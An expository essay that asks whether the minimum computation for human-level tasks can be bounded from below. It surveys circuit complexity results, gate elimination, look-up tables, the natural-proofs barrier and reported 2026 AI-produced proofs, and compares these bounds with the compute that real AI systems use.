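# Can the minimum computation for human-level task performance be bounded from below?

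## What a lower bound on computation is, and why it is harder to get than an upper bound

A lower bound on computation is an amount of computing below which no machine can do a given task, whatever program it runs. An upper bound is an amount that somebody has shown to be enough. Computer scientists look for both when they study sorting or multiplication, and both also make sense for human tasks such as recognising a face or following a conversation. Working AI systems supply upper bounds for many human tasks, but nobody has proved a lower bound for any of these tasks that comes near the amount of computing real systems use.

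Could a home computer from 1995, running the best program that could run on it, do a person's desk work, such as letters, accounts and reports, as well as the person does? If not, could anyone prove that it couldn't?

In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a written exchange with the AI governance researcher Richard Ngo, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky guesses that people could eventually get AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with a person's range of mental abilities) to run on a 1995 home computer, after a hundred or perhaps a thousand years of work. He adds that if a superintelligence wrote the program, a 286, a processor Intel released in 1982, would probably be enough. The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes guesses higher. According to the forum post *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, he thinks an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, would probably be enough with 16 GiB of memory. That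 card does more than a million times as many operations per second as a 1995 home computer. The post itself suggests that hardware might have to be held to about the 1985 level to be sure that no AGI could run on it. None of these figures comes with a proof, and anyone who hoped to prevent AGI by restricting hardware would need to know which to believe.

### Operations and gates

The usual unit of computation in AI is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP done per second. Suppose the 1995 machine does 50 million FLOP/s, a plausible round figure for the period. In an eight-hour day it does 50 million × 28,800 seconds, or about 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP. To prove that it cannot do the day's desk work, someone would have to prove that every possible method of doing the work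 takes more than that.

Mathematicians who try to prove lower bounds mostly count a smaller unit, the logic gate, which takes in one or two bits (zeros or ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an XOR gate outputs 1 only if exactly one of them is, and an inverter flips its single input. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of such gates that turns input bits into an answer, and its size is the number of gates in it.

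*'Bristol Fashion' MPC Circuits*, a library of ready-made circuits for cryptographers by Archer, Arribas Abril, Lu and colleagues, gives exact gate counts that can be used to convert FLOPs into gates. Its circuit for adding two 64-bit floating-point numbers has 15,637 gates, made up of 5,385 AND gates, 8,190 XOR gates and 2,062 inverters. Multiplying two such numbers takes 44,899. Adding two 64-bit whole numbers takes only 376, because most of the gates in the floating-point circuit are for lining up exponents, rounding and handling special cases. One FLOP at this precision is therefore a few tens of thousands of gates, and the 1995 machine's working day is roughly 4 × 10^16 gates, not counting the logic that fetches numbers from memory. Less precise arithmetic needs far fewer gates. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites about 3,000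 transistors for an 8-bit multiplication and more than 20,000 for a 32-bit one, and a gate usually takes several transistors.

These gate counts are upper bounds. Archer and colleagues report that an adder for n-bit numbers needs only n − 1 AND gates. Their design software kept recognising the adder and replacing it with the usual hardware circuit, which has more AND gates, until they found a workaround. Their total gate counts are probably not the smallest possible either, because cryptographers try to reduce the number of AND gates in particular. *Automated Synthesis of Optimized Circuits for Secure Computation* (Demmler, Dessouky and colleagues, 2015) presents circuits for a protocol in which XOR gates take almost no work to evaluate, and it counts only the AND gates as a circuit's size.

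### One example against every possible program

A single working system proves an upper bound. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, a program that transcribed continuous speech. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that it ran on a workstation doing 15 million instructions per second, with signal-processing circuitry that did the equivalent of another 100 million. The demonstration established an upper bound of 115 million instructions per second for transcribing speech as accurately as Sphinx II did, and it required no theory of speech.

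Proving an upper bound means showing that some system within the budget does the task, while proving a lower bound means showing that every system within the budget fails. That includes programs nobody has written, based on principles nobody has thought of, so showing that all existing programs fail is not enough. There are also too many possible systems to check one at a time. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits and 1,000 gates has far fewer gates than the floating-point adder above. Each gate can take its two inputs from any of the input bits or earlier gates, and can apply any of 16 possible functions to them. That allows about 10^6,600 wirings. Many are duplicates, but the number of distinct ones still has thousands of digits, so a lower bound needs an argument that rules them all out at once.

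Carlsmith, who examined the brain for evidence about computing requirements for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes throughout his work that it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is strictly required. Suppose, he says, you want to build a brick bridge over a river and know of an existing one made of 100,000 bricks. You can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you don't know how many fewer would do, because you studied one bridge and derived no limits on the efficiency of bridge-building. Similarly, his estimates for the brain, mostly between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, are estimates of how much computation is enough, not of the minimum.

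Such a count can greatly overestimate even the computation that the example itself does. A V100, a processor used for AI, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Carlsmith points out that someone who did not understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually does about 10^14 FLOP/s, some 200,000 times less.

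Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he expected at least some tasks for which the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and take up most of its resources. For those tasks, the amount of computation the brain does would be near the minimum. Carlsmith did not look into the claim. It seems plausible, given how long some of the brain's abilities have been evolving, but proving it for even one task would require a lower bound for that task, and few such bounds are known.

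Informal arguments for a lower bound tend to rule out only one way of writing the program. The forum post *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* argues that a Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with 64 KiB of memory and about 25,000 FLOP/s, cannot run an AGI. One of its reasons is that the machine could not even simulate a cube of matter ten units on a side, with nine four-byte numbers for each unit and both a beginning and an end state. That would take 72,000 bytes, and the machine has 65,536. But if the program stored each number in two bytes, the cube would take only 36,000 bytes and would fit. The post also says that a vocabulary of 20,000 words would not fit in memory *without compression*, but this qualification undermines most of the argument, since a compressed vocabulary might fit. The conclusion may well be true, but the post's reasoning does not exclude programs that store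 the data differently.

### What has to be fixed first

"The minimum computation for human-level performance" is not yet the name of any quantity. Carlsmith treats a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, and his examples come with a standard and a deadline: read a paper submitted to *Nature* and within a week write a review as good as an average peer reviewer's, or answer a new set of Putnam problems (a mathematics competition for undergraduates) perfectly within six hours. Relax the standard and the minimum can collapse. A coin gets half of all true-or-false questions right with no computation at all. (Putting a standard like "as good as an average reviewer" into mathematics is a difficulty of its own.)

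The deadline matters as much, as a small language model shows. *Is it possible to prevent AGI* recommends trying a model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, each stored in four bits. The post claims that in most conversations a model running on an ordinary PC seems at least as clever as a ten- or eleven-year-old, though this is a personal impression, not a measurement. A model of this kind does about two FLOP per parameter for every token (a unit of text, often a word or part of one) that it reads or writes. That is 2 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so the 1995 machine would take 40 seconds per token and about an hour and a half for a hundred-word reply. This is far too slow for conversation but fast enough for exchanging letters. Without a deadline, the total number of FLOP stays the same, but the minimum FLOP/s falls towards zero, because even a very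 slow machine with enough memory eventually finishes any finite computation.

The billion parameters fill 500 megabytes, far more than the 8 or 16 megabytes of memory in a typical home computer of 1995. Such a computer would have to reread nearly the whole model from disk for every token, which would probably take longer than the arithmetic.

### The look-up table

Memory can also replace operations, in principle without limit. A machine can multiply two 8-bit numbers by computing the product or by looking it up in a table of all 65,536 products. The table takes up 128 KiB, and once it exists the machine does no multiplication. A table for 16-bit numbers needs 17 gigabytes, and one for 32-bit numbers needs about 1.5 × 10^20 bytes.

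The philosopher Ned Block imagined the trick applied to conversation, as an objection to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and must decide whether it is a machine. Block's machine stores a reply to everything the judge could say. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calls it the Humongous Table Program. Running it takes almost no FLOP, because the program just follows one branch of the table for each character the judge types.

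The table would be enormous. If the judge can choose among 30 characters, there are 30^n possible messages of n characters, and the table needs a reply to each. At 54 characters, about ten words, the number of messages is around 10^80, the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all of those messages are gibberish, but McDermott insists that the table has to be exhaustive and must not rely on a vaguely imagined set of tricks, and a suspicious judge might well type gibberish on purpose. Even a table that left out the gibberish would be enormous. If on average only two continuations make sense after each character, which is roughly how predictable English is, the number of sensible messages doubles with every character and reaches 10^80 at 266 characters, or about fifty words.

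Shieber (2014), in *There can be no Turing-Test--passing memorizing machines*, derives a physical limit on the length of Turing Test that a memorising machine could pass. He starts from the age of the universe, then tightens the limit by considering communication time. A table spread over a great volume of space is slow to consult because signals from distant entries cannot travel faster than light, and the judge expects a timely reply. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports that such a machine could pass a test of no more than a few seconds.

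A look-up table is impractical for human-level work, but it rules out a meaningful lower bound stated in FLOP alone, because it brings the FLOP close to zero for every task with inputs of limited length. Carlsmith avoids this problem by assuming that his machines have as much memory as they need to keep their arithmetic units busy, but not the unrealistic amount that a giant look-up table would take. Boolean circuits avoid it by definition, because the table itself consists of gates, on the order of 2^n of them for n input bits, and they all count towards the circuit's size. This is one reason why mathematicians prefer circuits when they want a meaningful lower bound.

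A program can also use more operations to save memory. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a large simulation of a brain, storing the strength of every connection would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

### Running a system and finding it

McDermott argues for a rule that no sentient beings may have created the conversation table by acting out all the possible responses. Without such a rule, the thinking could have taken place earlier and somewhere else, and a count of the operations done during the conversation would miss it.

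Trained AI systems have the same split on a smaller scale. Inference compute is the number of operations needed to run a finished system on a task, and training compute is the number used to produce the system by learning. Carlsmith reports that ResNet-152, a neural network that classifies pictures, needs about 10^10 FLOP for one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Given enough memory, the 1995 machine could classify a picture with the network in a little over three minutes, but would need more than 6,000 years to train it.

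The two guesses in Ngo and Yudkowsky about the hardware on which an AGI could run differ in who finds the program. The requirement is a 1995 computer if human programmers find it, and a 286 if a superintelligence does. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes the FLOP/s required for a task, with no further conditions, from the FLOP/s required by a system that realistic training and engineering could produce.

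A lower bound on the computation needed to run a system implies some lower bound on training it, at least for training methods that run the system as they go. But even an enormous amount of training computation does not show that the finished system needs a lot of computation to run. Nor does it show that finding the system required that much, since a better method might have found it sooner. Strictly speaking, the least computation for producing a program is close to zero, because somebody could type in the right one by luck. Any serious lower bound on training therefore has to specify what the searcher knows at the start and which search methods are allowed. From here on, "minimum" without qualification means the least computation for running a finished system, and evidence about training is labeled as such.

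## What has been proved about the size of circuits

A lower bound on the size of circuits for a task also implies a lower bound on the running time of programs for it. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) states that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, finishes a task in T steps, then some circuit with on the order of T log T gates can do the same task.

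### Almost every function is hard

In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that nearly all functions need enormous circuits. He used a counting argument, which did not identify any specific function that needs one.

A yes/no question about n bits is a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of the 2^n possible inputs. Each answer can be 0 or 1 regardless of the others, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. That makes 2^8, or 256, functions for three bits and 2^65,536 for 16 bits.

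We can now bound the number of circuits with 16 input bits and 2,048 gates. Each gate again has 16 possible functions, and each of its two inputs has 2,064 possible sources, which we can round up to 4,096 for simplicity. Each gate then has at most 16 × 4,096 × 4,096 = 2^28 possible settings, and the whole circuit has at most 2^(28 × 2,048) = 2^57,344. Even if every one of these circuits computed a different function, they would cover at most one function in 2^8,192, so practically all functions of 16 bits need more than 2,048 gates.

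The same calculation works for any larger n. With s gates, where s is at least n, there are at most (64s²)^s circuits. If s is 2^n/(2n), this is far smaller than 2^(2^n), the number of functions of n bits. This overcounts, because it treats circuits that differ only in the numbering of their gates as different. Correcting for that roughly doubles the lower bound for large n and gives the usual form of Shannon's theorem, that almost all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates. A well-organised look-up table can compute any function with about the same number of gates, so almost all functions need about as many gates as the hardest ones.

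For 100 bits, 2^n/n is about 10^28 gates. Yet a chain of 99 XOR gates can compute whether an odd number of the 100 bits are ones. Shannon's argument applies to the set of all functions and gives no way to tell whether a particular function is hard or one of the rare easy ones. Nearly all the hard functions have no description shorter than their full table of answers, so nobody would ever pose them as tasks.

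Complexity theorists want a large lower bound for an explicit function, meaning one given by a definite rule. They usually require the function to be in NP, the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right hint. (For a sudoku, the hint is the completed grid.) Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, point out that nobody knew of an explicit function that circuits of 10n gates cannot compute. In November 2026, *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* still reported that no known bound for a function in NP grows faster than a constant times n.

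### One gate fewer than the number of inputs

If a function's answer depends on all n input bits, any circuit that computes it has at least n − 1 gates. This is the easiest lower bound to prove for a particular function. Suppose the smallest such circuit has s gates. Each input bit must have at least one wire leading out of it, or it could not affect the answer. Each gate except the last must have one too, or we could delete it. So there are at least n + s − 1 wires. Every wire ends at a gate, and each gate takes in at most two, so there are at most 2s wires. Therefore n + s − 1 ≤ 2s, which gives s ≥ n − 1.

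The bound of n − 1 is exact for the odd-or-even question. A proof of a larger bound for some other function has to use more than the fact that the function depends on every bit.

### Removing gates one input at a time

All the record lower bounds for explicit functions come from gate elimination. One takes the smallest circuit for the function, fixes one input bit to 0 or 1, and counts the gates that become unnecessary. If the remaining circuit computes a function of the same kind with one fewer input bit, the step can be repeated, and the total number of gates removed is a lower bound on the circuit's size.

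The parity function, also called XOR, outputs 1 when an odd number of its n input bits are 1. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that a circuit of AND gates, OR gates and inverters needs at least 3(n − 1) gates to compute it, not counting the inverters. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) reworks his proof.

Some gate G must take both its inputs directly from input bits, x and y. The bit x must also feed a second gate, H. If x fed only G, we could choose a value of y that fixes G's output (0 for an AND gate, 1 for an OR gate), and x would no longer affect the answer. That cannot happen with parity, because flipping any bit always flips the answer.

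Fixing x to the value that makes G's output constant lets us remove G. We can also remove H, since a gate with one constant input either has a constant output or passes on its other input, perhaps inverted. At least one more gate is then unnecessary. If G feeds a gate other than H, that gate now has a constant input. If G feeds only H, both of H's inputs are constant, so H's output is constant and the gate it feeds is unnecessary. The remaining circuit computes the parity of n − 1 bits, possibly inverted. Repeating the argument until one bit is left removes at least three gates each time, so the original circuit has at least 3(n − 1) gates.

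When XOR gates are available again, parity needs only n − 1 gates, and the method becomes much weaker. Fixing one input of an AND gate can make its output constant, which simplifies the gates that use that output. When one input of an XOR gate is fixed, the output still depends on the other input, so the method can often remove only that gate.

### From 3n to 4n

The following record lower bounds on circuit size apply to circuits that can use any two-input gate. They hold for large n, up to terms that become negligible compared with n. Larry Stockmeyer and Wolfgang Paul had proved a bound of 2.5n by 1977, and Norbert Blum proved 3n in 1984.

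Blum's record lasted more than thirty years. *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function* (Find, Golovnev and colleagues, 2015) raised it to (3 + 1/86)n. The function is an affine disperser, which means that it never becomes constant when its inputs must satisfy a limited number of XOR equations. The proof can therefore replace a bit with the XOR of several others, where older proofs could only fix it to 0 or 1, so it can also make XOR gates constant. Find and colleagues also had to extend the definition of a circuit to allow cycles. A later revision corrected an error in one part of the long case analysis. Li and Yang raised the bound to 3.1n in a paper presented in 2022.

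The record rose again in 2026. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (October 2026) credits a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam with 3.5n. Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, also give 3.5n as the record for functions in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. According to Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, a 3 November 2026 revision of Mishra and Santhanam's preprint raises the figure to 4n. The revision has hardly had time to be peer reviewed, so 3.1n is the safer figure, though 4n is likely correct. It makes little difference to this question which figure is right.

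Raising the lower bound from 3n to 4n took 42 years, and there are known limits to what gate elimination can be used to prove. Mishra and Santhanam's function is in P, so it is easy by the usual standards of the field. Researchers choose such functions because they suit the method, and the bound applies to other functions only if someone finds a way to transfer it.

### A famous hard problem

Yianni and Allahyar wanted a bound for 3-SAT, a problem that people already cared about. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

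A known lower bound for another function can be carried over to 3-SAT by translating that function into 3-SAT, but the bound weakens if the formula is much longer than the original input. If a translation turns t bits into a formula of t² bits, for example, a bound of 4t gates is only four times the square root of the formula's length, which is worse than the elementary bound. Yianni and Allahyar avoid this by encoding small functions in the names of the variables, which are strings of bits. Some clauses force chosen variables to be false, and the rest require only at least one variable that no clause has forced. Deciding whether the formula is satisfiable then amounts to running many copies of a test on the names, and nearly all the bits of the formula remain free to vary.

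The proof gives each XOR-type gate a weight of 7 and each AND-type gate a weight of 4, with small deductions for certain input wirings. Each time it fixes one of L free bits, the total weight falls by at least 14, so the circuit's total weight is at least about 14L. The circuit must also have at least L − 1 AND-type gates, because the function, written as a polynomial, contains a product of all L bits, and only AND-type gates can multiply terms. Raising the weight of those gates from 4 to 7 therefore adds at least about 3L. Every gate now has a weight of at most 7 and the total is at least about 17L, so the circuit has at least about (17/7)L gates. Since L is close to n, the bound is about 2.43n.

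This improves on the previous bound of n − 1 for the same encoding. The authors developed the argument themselves and used AI tools for several tasks, including help with checking it in Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof written in its formal language. The Lean proof covers both the bound for large n and an exact inequality for finite sizes. The proved lower bound for perhaps the best-known hard problem in computer science is therefore less than two and a half gates per input bit.

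### A photograph

ResNet-152, the image classifier whose compute requirements Carlsmith reports, takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour channels and 8 bits per channel, such a picture has 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits. One yes/no question about such a picture is whether there is a dog in it.

The elementary bound gives 1,204,223 gates, provided every bit matters. A bit matters if flipping it alone changes the right answer for at least one picture. This is a weak condition, but it is not obviously true of the lowest bit of one colour in a corner pixel, which changes that colour's brightness by one step in 255. A classifier that ignored the four lowest bits of each channel would probably do nearly as well, and it would read only 602,112 bits, which halves the bound. A 4n bound for the dog question would give 4,816,896 gates, but nobody has proved one.

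To compare these figures with real systems, we convert them to FLOP using the gate counts of Archer and colleagues' 64-bit floating-point circuits. The elementary bound equals 77 additions or 27 multiplications, and the hypothetical 4n bound equals 308 or 107. ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOP per picture, roughly 50 million times the hypothetical 4n bound.

Using 64-bit arithmetic makes the bound look smaller than 8-bit arithmetic would. Carlsmith's transistor count for an 8-bit multiplication is equivalent to perhaps 750 gates, so 4.8 million gates would be enough for about 6,400 multiplications. ResNet-152 still performs over a million times more.

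If half of ResNet-152's operations are additions and half are multiplications, 10^10 of them take about 3 × 10^14 gates at 64-bit precision, or 250 million gates per input bit. Proving that the network is close to the smallest possible would therefore require raising the coefficient in the lower bound from 4 to the hundreds of millions. The improvement from Blum's 3n to Find and colleagues' result took three decades and adds 14,003 gates to the bound for an input of this size, fewer than a single floating-point addition requires.

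Shannon's theorem, by contrast, gives a figure that is far too high. Almost all yes/no questions about pictures of this size need around 10^362,501 gates, so the questions people actually ask about pictures are extremely untypical. A useful lower bound for vision has to fall between a few million and a few hundred trillion gates, and neither method gives a bound in that range for any specific function.

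### Counting arithmetic instead of gates

Arithmetic circuits are another kind of circuit, in which each gate adds or multiplies whole numbers, fractions or variables. Their size is close to a count of FLOP, so lower bounds on it look more relevant to AI. Chukhin and colleagues report that the strongest proved lower bound for an explicit polynomial in t variables whose degree does not grow too fast is only t log t, up to a constant factor.

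On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of the 1979 conjecture VP ≠ VNP. It implies that some polynomials with simple definitions need arithmetic circuits whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. The usual example is the permanent of a square table of numbers. To compute it, you choose one entry from each row and column, multiply them together, and add up the products over all such choices. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both companies also published Lean versions, and that Anthropic's passed an outside check by three independently written verifiers. It found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. VP ≠ VNP does not by itself imply anything about circuits made of logic gates.

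The next day OpenAI claimed a lower bound for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), the operation on which neural networks spend most of their FLOP. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. For n = 1,024, the bound is about 3 million. The school method takes 1.07 billion multiplications and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes about 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

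The Lean version of the matrix result covers only circuits without division, which is narrower than the paper's claim. The rest of the claim depends on the company's manuscript, which is a different kind of evidence from a machine-checked theorem. OpenAI itself warns that its manuscripts still need checking, and Xataka reports that the company had to withdraw three papers in October because of a sign error. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson is more trusting, and his working assumption in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) is that any proof coming directly from either company is correct unless there is information to the contrary. He is probably right about most of them.

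Even if the matrix bound is correct, it applies only to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices. ResNet-152 recognises dogs by multiplying matrices, but nobody has shown that recognising dogs requires matrix multiplication, or that the products must be exact.

### A problem that needs 10^125 gates

Chukhin and colleagues list some larger bounds for functions that are harder to compute. The class E^NP contains the problems that a machine can solve in exponential time if it can also get instant answers to questions in NP. Until October 2026, nobody had proved a bound above a constant times n even for this class. Then OpenAI announced a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. If the algorithm is correct, known theorems imply that some problem in E^NP needs on the order of n√(log n) gates for infinitely many input lengths. The factor √(log n) is only about 4.5 for an input of 1.2 million bits. A slightly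 different class, symmetric exponential time, contains problems that need nearly the largest circuits possible.

Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer's *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic* (2002) gives a numerical lower bound, first proved in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis. It concerns a logic for making statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers, such as "every non-empty finite set has a largest member". An algorithm can decide whether any statement in this logic is true. But a circuit that does so for all statements of up to 610 symbols needs at least 10^125 gates, too many to fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton.

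The proof begins with Shannon's count, which shows that some functions are too hard for any circuit of a given size s. It then lists all functions of the right number of bits in a fixed order and takes the first that no circuit with s gates computes. This rule is definite, though impractical to follow. The important step is expressing it in the logic. A finite set of whole numbers can represent a string of bits, with 5 in the set if the fifth bit is a one, so a statement about all finite sets can be a statement about all circuits, or all tables of answers. A fairly short formula can therefore express "the first function that no circuit with s gates computes gives 1 on input x".

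If a circuit decides every formula up to that length, it can be turned into a circuit for the hard function by wiring in the fixed part of the formula and leaving only the symbols for x free. The original circuit must therefore have more than s gates, minus a small allowance for translating x into symbols. By Shannon's estimate, a function of about 424 bits can already need 10^125 gates, so x is short enough to leave room in the formula for the definition.

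The argument works because the logic can describe a search through all circuits of a given size. The method applies only to problems that can encode enormous computations in this way. To apply it to vision, you would need a photograph that encodes the question "what does the first function too hard for s gates give on this input?" and a standard of human-level performance that requires the right answer. A person looking at the photograph could not give that answer. The same question can be asked in English, but a system can fail to answer it and still perform at human level.

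### Bigger boards

Most hardness theorems, including the one for chess, do not give a number for any particular size. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein's *Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n* (1981) extends the rules to boards of any size, with more pieces as the board grows. It shows that the time needed to decide who wins from a given position then grows exponentially with the size of the board. The proof, like Stockmeyer and Meyer's, builds long computations into the problem. On a big enough board, you can arrange the pieces so that play follows the steps of a computation and the result determines the winner.

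None of this limits the ordinary game. The 8-by-8 board has a fixed, finite number of positions, somewhere around 10^45, and a theorem about growth has nothing to grow there. Suppose the exponential bound were 2^(n/100) steps. It would pass a billion at a board 3,000 squares wide, and at n = 8 it would come to 1.06 steps. Perfect play on the real board may need an enormous computation, or there may be a short program for it that nobody has found. (Programs that beat every human player already run on phones.)

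Each of the 64 squares on a real chess board is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. That takes 4 bits per square, so a position takes 256 bits, plus one for whose turn it is. If all 257 bits affect who wins, the elementary bound is 256 gates, fewer than Archer and colleagues' circuit uses to add two 64-bit whole numbers.

The 3-SAT bound is also weaker at a fixed size than for large n. Yianni and Allahyar's inequality for finite sizes gives the bound for an input about as long as the photograph. A formula with 32,767 clauses has 1,572,816 bits, which at 17/7 gates per bit would require 3.8 million gates. The inequality gives a lower bound of only 1,762,395 gates, or 1.12 per bit, because the terms that become negligible for very large n are still large at this size.

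Aaronson wrote in November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would show that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in a time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. By itself, it would not establish how many gates a circuit needs to solve 3-SAT for formulas of any particular length, let alone to recognize a dog in a picture.

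## Why no proof reaches vision, language or reasoning

To prove that no circuit below a certain size computes a function, mathematicians have to show that every circuit below that size gets at least one input wrong. For parity, *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* gives an algorithm that takes any circuit with fewer than 3(n − 1) AND and OR gates and quickly finds a string of n bits on which the circuit is wrong. A similar proof for the dog question would have to find, for every small circuit, a picture that the circuit gets wrong. It would need a rule that gives the right answer for every possible picture, and nobody can write that rule down.

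### Writing down the task

People who build image classifiers define the task by a collection of pictures and the answers that people gave for them. But a finite collection can only support a weak lower bound, because a circuit can identify each picture by a short fingerprint and look up its answer. Suppose the collection has 10,000 different pictures, half of them with dogs. Each bit of the fingerprint records whether a random half of the picture's 1,204,224 bits contains an odd number of ones. Two different pictures get the same result with a probability of one half, so with 26 such bits, they share a fingerprint with a probability of one in 67 million. The collection has only about 50 million pairs, so some set of random choices gives every picture its own fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint takes about 15.7 million XOR gates, and comparing it with the fingerprints of the 5,000 dog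 pictures takes about another 130,000 gates.

So a circuit of under 16 million gates passes the test perfectly, while ResNet-152 uses the equivalent of 3 × 10^14 gates. But the small circuit is useless on any picture outside the collection. To exclude it, the definition has to cover new pictures, for which the right answer is whatever people would say. A proof about the function that maps pictures to those answers would need a mathematical description of how people see.

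Real tasks also allow some errors and involve only the inputs that occur in practice. Suppose the task is to decide whether a black-and-white picture of 1,000,001 pixels is mostly white. The split can be 500,001 to 500,000, so any pixel can change the answer, and the elementary bound is a million gates. But if real pictures are never closer than 60 to 40, a random sample of 101 pixels gives the right answer about 98% of the time, and a few hundred gates can count them. Complexity theorists study this average case, in which the inputs come from a probability distribution and the circuit may make a few mistakes. Proving a lower bound for this case requires specifying the distribution as well as the function, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs that people take.

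Language is harder to specify than vision. A good review of a scientific paper can take countless forms, and a proof would have to rule out small circuits that produce any of them. Some reasoning is easy to specify, though. "Print a Lean proof of this statement in under a million characters, if there is one" is an exact task, because Lean decides whether an answer is right. (It is also harder than human-level reasoning, since the worst case includes statements that no person could prove.)

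Today's lower bounds would be small even if image recognition had an exact definition. For example, we could define the right answer for any picture as whatever ResNet-152 outputs. That is an explicit function that anyone with the network can compute, yet the known methods would still give a bound of at most a few gates per input bit. The lack of a definition would matter if the methods improved, because a bound on reproducing ResNet-152 exactly would include reproducing its mistakes, and a network with the same accuracy but different mistakes might be far smaller.

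### Proofs that treat machines as black boxes

In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), the complexity theorist Michael Sipser says of P versus NP, "There's no road map." Theorists do know that several promising approaches won't work.

An old way to show that a problem is hard is to design a machine that runs each faster machine in turn and gives the opposite answer. The argument depends only on the fact that one machine can run another, not on how either works. It would therefore still hold if every machine could consult the same oracle, an imaginary box that answers questions of some kind in one step. Theorists say that such a proof relativises.

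In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described two oracles which show that no relativising proof can settle whether P equals NP. The first answers questions so hard that, with its help, finding a solution becomes as easy as checking one, so P equals NP. The second holds, for each length n, either one secret string of n bits or none, and reveals only whether a string you submit is the secret one. A machine given a secret string of 100 bits as a hint can confirm it with one question, but a machine without the hint may have to try all 2^100 strings to find out whether one exists. With this oracle, P differs from NP. A relativising proof that P differs from NP would also have to hold with the first oracle, where they are equal, and a relativising proof that they are equal would have to hold with the second, where they differ.

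Gate elimination avoids this barrier because it examines individual gates. *Convergent Gate Elimination* reports that neither relativisation nor its later extension, algebrisation, is known to limit the method. Relativisation explains why general arguments about programs fail, but not why gate elimination has proved lower bounds of only a few gates per input bit.

### Natural proofs

In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found an obstacle for proofs that do examine the internal structure of circuits. The obstacle is easiest to see in shallow circuits, which have a fixed number of layers but whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. Johan Håstad's Switching Lemma implies that if you fix most of the input bits of a small shallow circuit at random, the circuit usually becomes so simple that fixing a few more bits makes its output constant. Parity is not constant as long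 as any input bit is free, so no small shallow circuit can compute it.

The proof relies on a property of parity: it does not become constant when you fix most of its input bits. *The Switching Lemma shows what the Switching Lemma cannot prove* (Loff, Sherif and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three conditions that make such a proof "natural". The property must be useful (no easy function has it), large (a noticeable fraction of all functions have it) and constructive (a computer can check for it efficiently, given the function's full table of answers). For a function of 16 bits, a computer can check whether any of the about nine million ways to fix 11 of the bits makes the function constant. For a random function, there is a 99.6% chance that none of them does.

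Razborov and Rudich showed that all the circuit lower bounds known at the time had natural proofs. They also showed that if secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can establish that a function needs more gates than any fixed power of n. Cryptographers design pseudorandom functions to have small circuits but tables of answers that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. The property used in such a natural proof would be an efficient test that does distinguish them, because it would reject every function with a small circuit, including the pseudorandom ones, and accept a good share of truly random functions.

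The argument depends on the unproved assumption that secure pseudorandom functions exist. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reports that Aaronson is almost certain that AI companies hold results that break some encryption now in use. He does not know which, and he says this is far from a fast way to factor large numbers. Even if a widely used system such as RSA were broken, the barrier would remain as long as some pseudorandom function was still sufficiently secure.

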